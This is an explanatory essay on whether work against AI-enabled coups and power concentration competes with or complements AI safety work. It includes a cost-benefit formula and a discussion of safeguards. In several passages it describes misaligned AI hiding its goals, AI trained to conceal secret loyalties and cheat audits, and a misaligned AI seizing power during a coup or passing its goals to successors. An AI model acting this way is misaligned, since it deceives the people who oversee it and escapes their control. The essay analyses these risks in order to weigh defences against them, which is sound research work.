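Work to prevent power concentration could also make biorisk worse. Sharing the best AI widely limits any one group's power, but it also gives that AI to people who want to build weapons. Chris Leong raised this problem in a 6 May 2024 comment on Todd's post, making a "strong bet" that most interventions against power concentration would do more harm than good by spreading technologies that society can't adequately defend against.

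A LessWrong commenter later expanded on the argument, saying that if AI makes cheap weapons that are much easier to use than to stop, somebody has to restrict the most powerful systems and have enough power to enforce the restrictions. Defences would have to work against every such weapon, deterrence would break down as the number of armed groups grew, and policing the weapons' ingredients might take more surveillance than policing the AI. Releasing a powerful model is also irreversible. The commenter therefore preferred a small number of superintelligences under wide political control, perhaps with a legislature voting on their priorities.

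The same commenter expected that even a single ruler would probably leave everyone well off, which makes the trade much easier to accept. Someone who expects a cruel ruler could agree about the weapons and still refuse to give one person that much power. Another participant agreed that some concentration was probably necessary, but was unsure how much, and suggested spreading power while building up defences. This might fail if some groups had far better AI than others.

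80,000 Hours accepts that catastrophic misuse of bioweapons would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, but argues that regulation, international coordination and technical safeguards can also reduce the risk, and that a struggle to become the sole actor could make everyone more reckless. Sharing AI more widely would let more of society use it for defence, and needn't increase misuse if developers can make the shared models safe enough. Much of the argument depends on that last condition, which developers were not meeting, according to the EA Forum post that favoured biosecurity.

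Where open access isn't safe, 80,000 Hours suggests giving the best AI to several trusted parties, such as Congress and independent auditors. This would limit a company's advantage without giving everyone access to the same system. But somebody still has to choose those parties. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026) objects that a few private companies are already becoming the ones who decide who can work at the frontier, in the name of safety. Konwinski agrees that keeping powerful systems from bad actors is critical, but thinks the distribution of power matters just as much.

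The conflict is narrower than Leong's bet implies. Most of the measures that 80,000 Hours lists, including audits for secret loyalties, protection for whistleblowers and training AI to obey the law, don't require giving anyone a more capable model. It concludes overall that power concentration might raise or lower the other risks from AI. Biodefence can also ease the conflict. Even the commenter who wanted tight restrictions supported investing in it, because better defences let people safely share more capable AI.

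## Whether work on power concentration takes people and money from better uses

Someone can agree with Forethought about the danger of coups and still not want anyone to leave AI safety to work on preventing them. Few people can do original research on advanced AI or run an organisation that does, and they can't spend the same years on both coups and alignment. If AI takeover is the bigger danger, moving them from alignment to coup prevention could make the world less safe. Few writers have set out this argument in full, and 80,000 Hours doesn't include it among the five main objections it answers in its profile. Cotra's advice that some generalists should leave AI for biosecurity is similar, but Cotra wasn't criticising work on power concentration.

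A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* proposed another alternative, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe. The commenter called the ban a stopgap but thought it was the best idea available and that leaving it out of the profile was a bad omission. A ban that worked would hold off both AI takeover and human rule through a superintelligence. Someone replied that power could become dangerously concentrated without superintelligence, so the ban might have to cover weaker AI too and start pretty soon.

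### How small the field is

80,000 Hours knows of a few dozen people working on power concentration, only some of them full time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round it knew of was a $4 million programme, though more money was available privately. In his May 2026 reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour, adjusted for quality, into AI safety as into power concentration. He saw the new interest in power concentration partly as a correction of this imbalance.

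If MacAskill is right, moving 1% of AI safety's resources to work on power concentration would expand that work by 10% to 100%, so a modest shift would take little from AI safety. Hutchinson also thought the growth of alignment research was some reason to believe that one more person matters less there than before.

A commenter from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, wanted ten times as many people usefully working on power concentration by 2027. The commenter thought the risk was at least as great as that of AI takeover, and invited applications for career-change funding from people with plans. But they expected the first 50 people to have a rough time, because much of the work would be figuring out what the problem is.

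The figure of "a few dozen" could soon be out of date, and MacAskill's range is a guess. The size of the field also depends on who is counted. 80,000 Hours points out that many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against concentrated power in general, and some of their work would make an AI-enabled coup harder. Its list of organisations that have studied or shown interest in the problem includes Apollo Research and Redwood Research, which also work on misalignment. A researcher there might move between the two problems without changing jobs.

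### How much good the next person does

Suppose, purely for illustration, that human takeover is a tenth as bad as AI takeover, and that the two are equally likely and equally tractable. Suppose also that returns fall in proportion to the number of people already working, so that doubling a field halves the good done by its next recruit. Then:

Good done by the next person on power concentration ÷ good done by the next person on AI safety = (relative badness) × (relative likelihood) × (AI safety staff ÷ power concentration staff)

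If AI safety has 10 times the staff, this comes to 0.1 × 1 × 10 = 1, and the next person does equal good in either field. If it has 100 times the staff, the next person does 10 times as much good on power concentration as on AI safety. The table holds the one-tenth fixed and varies the likelihoods.

| Likelihood of human takeover compared with AI takeover | 10 times the staff in AI safety | 30 times | 100 times |
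|---|---|---|---|
| A third as likely | 0.33 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Equally likely | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Three times as likely | 3 | 9 | 30 |

Greenblatt's 35% for AI takeover and the rough 12% for a small group controlling the future would put us near the top row, although the two figures aren't quite comparable. In that row, power concentration is the better use of people and money only if AI safety has more than about 30 times as many staff, which is in the middle of MacAskill's range.

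The advantage also shrinks as people switch fields. If 30 people work on power concentration and 3,000 on AI safety, and the two takeovers are equally likely, the first person to switch does about ten times as much good as before. After 270 people have switched, the fields have 300 and 2,730 people, a ratio of about nine to one, and the next person does slightly more good by staying in AI safety. On these numbers, the Coefficient Giving commenter's tenfold growth is about right, and splitting the workforce evenly would be a serious mistake.

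The one-tenth figure, from Davidson's footnote on LessWrong, was a concession. In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leaned towards thinking human takeover the worse of the two. If they're equally bad, every number in the table is ten times as large. A commenter on *New 80k problem profile* argued instead that most people's selfish wants would be satisfied long before they had used up a galaxy, so their altruism would decide what happens to the rest. On that view, a human takeover might do very little harm. 80,000 Hours finds a version of this hope plausible, partly because AI might make even powerless people rich, but doesn't find it very compelling.

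Tractability may be the shakiest assumption. 80,000 Hours is encouraged that almost everyone, including most powerful people, would lose out if one small group took control, but it concedes that the forces behind power concentration may be too strong to stop. If self-improving AI gave one developer a huge lead, that developer might decide what happened next. The rule that returns fall steadily also fits a new field poorly. Early recruits may achieve little, or they could be the most valuable of all if they find something that hundreds of others can work on.

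### Whether a coup could prevent something worse

The calculation so far treats every human takeover prevented as a pure gain. A LessWrong commenter thought this was a mistake in Forethought's footnote. The commenter argued that if a human takeover is only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, and if it ends the race between developers that creates most of the risk of AI takeover, then it might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, and preventing coups would be harmful. The argument assumes that the chance of AI takeover is above 10% and that a human takeover would replace AI takeovers and futures with no takeover in proportion to how likely each was.

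It helps to write this out. Let an AI takeover cost 1 and a future without any takeover cost 0. Then define:

- *h*, how bad a human takeover is on that scale
- *a*, the share of the outcomes replaced by a human takeover that would have been AI takeovers
- *c*, the extra AI takeover risk that coup attempts create for each unit of risk that a coup succeeds

Suppose the chance of a successful coup rises by one percentage point. That adds *h* points of expected loss. The point has to come from somewhere, and a share *a* of it comes from AI takeover, which saves *a* points. Coup attempts that go wrong add *c* points back. So:

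Change in expected loss per unit of added coup probability = *h* − *a* + *c*

If the result is positive, coups make the future worse and preventing them helps. If it's negative, preventing them does harm.

If *h* = 0.1, *c* = 0 and *a* = 0.35 (Greenblatt's figure for AI takeover), the result is −0.25 and the objection succeeds. Under the commenter's second condition, *a* would be a little higher, because the 35% is a share of all futures, including those with a human takeover. If *a* is only 0.05, the result is +0.05 and preventing coups helps. It also helps if *a* stays at 0.35 but *c* is 0.3, meaning that attempted coups cause three extra AI takeovers for every ten coups that succeed. If *h* = 1, preventing coups can't do harm on this model, because *a* can't be more than 1.

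Finnveden, who co-wrote the Forethought report, agreed that the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup. The race inside that country would be over, and AI able to seize a country would have given power to the person who asked for it, which suggests that alignment was working.

But Finnveden argued that *a* should be low for the same reason. Anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup has to trust the AI with enormous power, and can't easily use people to keep it in check, because most people oppose the coup. A misaligned AI would have an excellent chance to take power for itself. If it doesn't, it probably wasn't misaligned, and AI takeover was unlikely with or without the coup. Successful coups would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over. If the AI is misaligned, a coup attempt could let it take over the world, which makes *c* larger than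 zero.

80,000 Hours mentions that people who suspect that AI is misaligned may be less willing to attempt a coup with it, since it might turn on them. This would strengthen the reply, because coups would then happen mostly where alignment looked good, and *a* would be even lower. But it would also reduce *c* by discouraging the attempts most likely to end in an AI takeover.

Another participant doubted that a coup would make the world much safer from AI. Countries would still be racing each other, and a misaligned AI might keep using a human ruler until it no longer needed one. Also, if a coup in the United States were possible, the world must have neglected simple precautions against something almost nobody wants, and probably basic alignment work too. This last point partly conflicts with Finnveden's case for a low *a*, because it implies that AI takeover was fairly likely anyway, but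 it also implies that the coup wouldn't offer much protection.

Finnveden answered that a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race as well, but admitted that this argument fails if the race is close. Finnveden also thought it was largely a matter of definition whether a takeover by a ruler whom AI is certain to displace eventually counts as a human or an AI takeover. Under either definition, the loss from such a takeover in the formula is close to 1, not 0.1.

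A longer reply in the thread gave further reasons to expect a high *c*. If the winner of the race can become a dictator with the losers at their mercy, everyone has more reason to race. A misaligned AI could also divide and rule by offering ambitious people power in return for influence, much as the commenter believed the conquistadors had done. And someone planning a coup might train AI to hide its loyalties and cheat on audits, get a single company's systems into the army, or carry out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it, all of which would help a misaligned AI.

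Nobody in the exchange estimated *a* or *c*. Finnveden's argument is a good reason to think *a* is below the overall chance of AI takeover, but how far below depends on whether a misaligned AI would try to take over during the coup or wait. If *h* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.35, preventing coups helps only if *c* exceeds 0.25, which is a large effect to assume without measuring it. Even when preventing coups helps, the benefit can be much smaller than it first appears. With *a* at 0.05 and *c* at zero, preventing a coup is worth half of what the earlier table assumed, and AI safety would need 20 times the staff, not 10, before the next person did equal good on power concentration.

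### Which safeguards help against both dangers

The formula covers work that changes only the chance of a coup. Most real safeguards also directly affect the chance of AI takeover, and Finnveden thought anyone who accepts the one-tenth figure has to check each safeguard carefully.

Alignment audits can help find goals that an AI system is hiding, whether a chief executive planted them or they emerged by accident in training. Finnveden said it would be great if fear of coups led governments to insist on many more of these audits. A secret loyalty may be easier to find than an accidental goal. 80,000 Hours notes that creating a secret loyalty might take unusual training data. Auditors could look for that data, but an accidental goal needn't leave such an obvious trace.

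**Information security** makes it harder for insiders or intruders to tamper with a system. According to the longer reply in the thread, it could also stop a misaligned AI from passing its own goals on to the next generation, which might be crucial. Better security also slows the spread of AI to other developers, which concentrates power somewhat, but 80,000 Hours expects the benefit to outweigh this.

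**Limits on what AI may do** also address both dangers, according to the same reply. They include guardrails, measures to contain a system that might be misaligned, and clear rules for AI in government and the army, where vague instructions give a human or an AI more room to seize power. Forethought wants militaries to buy AI from several providers and never let one person direct enough of it to stage a coup. That should help against misalignment too, unless the providers' systems all fail in the same way. Training AI to obey the law would hinder a human plotter but is less useful against misalignment, because training that fails to give an AI the intended goals may also fail to teach it respect for the law.

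Transparency about what AI can do and who is using large amounts of computing power probably helps with both, though the longer reply was less sure of this. Someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might worry that disclosure would hinder that company, but the commenter didn't think any company deserved that trust. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar says transparency is a good candidate for a measure that counters several routes to power concentration at once, which is useful while nobody knows which route matters most.

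Spreading AI among more actors involves harder trade-offs. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States so that no single country controls the computing power. It also says that competition tempts developers to skimp on safety, so keeping more of them competing could raise the risk of AI takeover. That probably depends on whether the new data centres support rival developers or just give other governments a say over existing developers.

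**A single centralised project** is where work on power concentration and work on misalignment conflict most clearly. The commenter who wrote the longer reply guessed that merging all frontier development into one project would raise the risk of human takeover and lower the risk from misalignment. The commenter concluded that people worried about human takeover should be wary of opposing such a project, and people worried about misalignment should be wary of promoting it. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralisation unless it's necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any such project against coups. How much extra risk of human takeover is acceptable depends on *h*. Ignoring pre-emption, a project that cut the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point would be worth up to ten extra percentage points of human takeover risk if *h* is 0.1, but only one if *h* is 1.

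A coup-proof project wouldn't satisfy everyone either. Otto, commenting under Forethought's announcement on the EA Forum on 17 April 2025, was even more worried about people not represented by whoever controlled a superhuman AI. If one government controlled it, those people would include everyone in every other country, even without a coup. Otto thought only United Nations control might be acceptable.

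Davidson suggested that work on coups could also help with misalignment, because fear of coups might persuade governments to slow AI development even if fear of AI takeover doesn't. Otto agreed that the public might grasp the danger of coups more easily, but thought that people who opposed a pause mostly doubted that AI was capable enough to be dangerous. They would presumably also doubt that it could stage a coup.

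This overlap weakens the argument that work on power concentration takes people and money from better uses. An auditor who switches from looking for accidental goals to looking for secret loyalties still does much of the same work. The argument is stronger against work specific to power concentration, such as drafting contracts that stop a government or a company from gaining too much influence over the other, or working out in detail how a coup might happen.

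### How the work could backfire

Detailed study of coups is also the work that ambitious people could most easily misuse. 80,000 Hours concedes that publicity might give them ideas, start a scramble for power, or provoke opposition from those who stand to gain. It recommends focusing on measures that are hard to misuse, such as audits and transparency, rather than on detailed threat models. The Forethought report, on which its profile relies, is a detailed threat model. That report might still have been worth publishing, since people can't design good safeguards without some idea of what they're guarding against, but the case for publishing a tenth such report is weaker.

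80,000 Hours also recommends less adversarial language, and considers "power concentration" less inflammatory than "power grabs", the term in the title of its own page from April 2025. It says that people who lack good judgement on such matters, or who have nobody with good judgement to advise them, should probably work on something else. This advice matters more because the field is small. One careless person among 30 can do more to shape how governments and companies see the problem than one among 3,000, though a newcomer to a small field can also do more good.

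A commenter on LessWrong imagined political leaders responding to the warning by putting their own allies in charge of supervising AI companies, acting against people they dislike, and racing even faster against China, all in the name of preventing a coup. The commenter raised this as something to consider and didn't really endorse it. Someone replied that trying to seize power first is a bad strategy, because only one person or a small group can succeed and allies often turn on each other, so almost everyone would do better to join together and prevent any coup. The commenter agreed but wasn't sure leaders would see it that way. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union kept installing and supporting dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.
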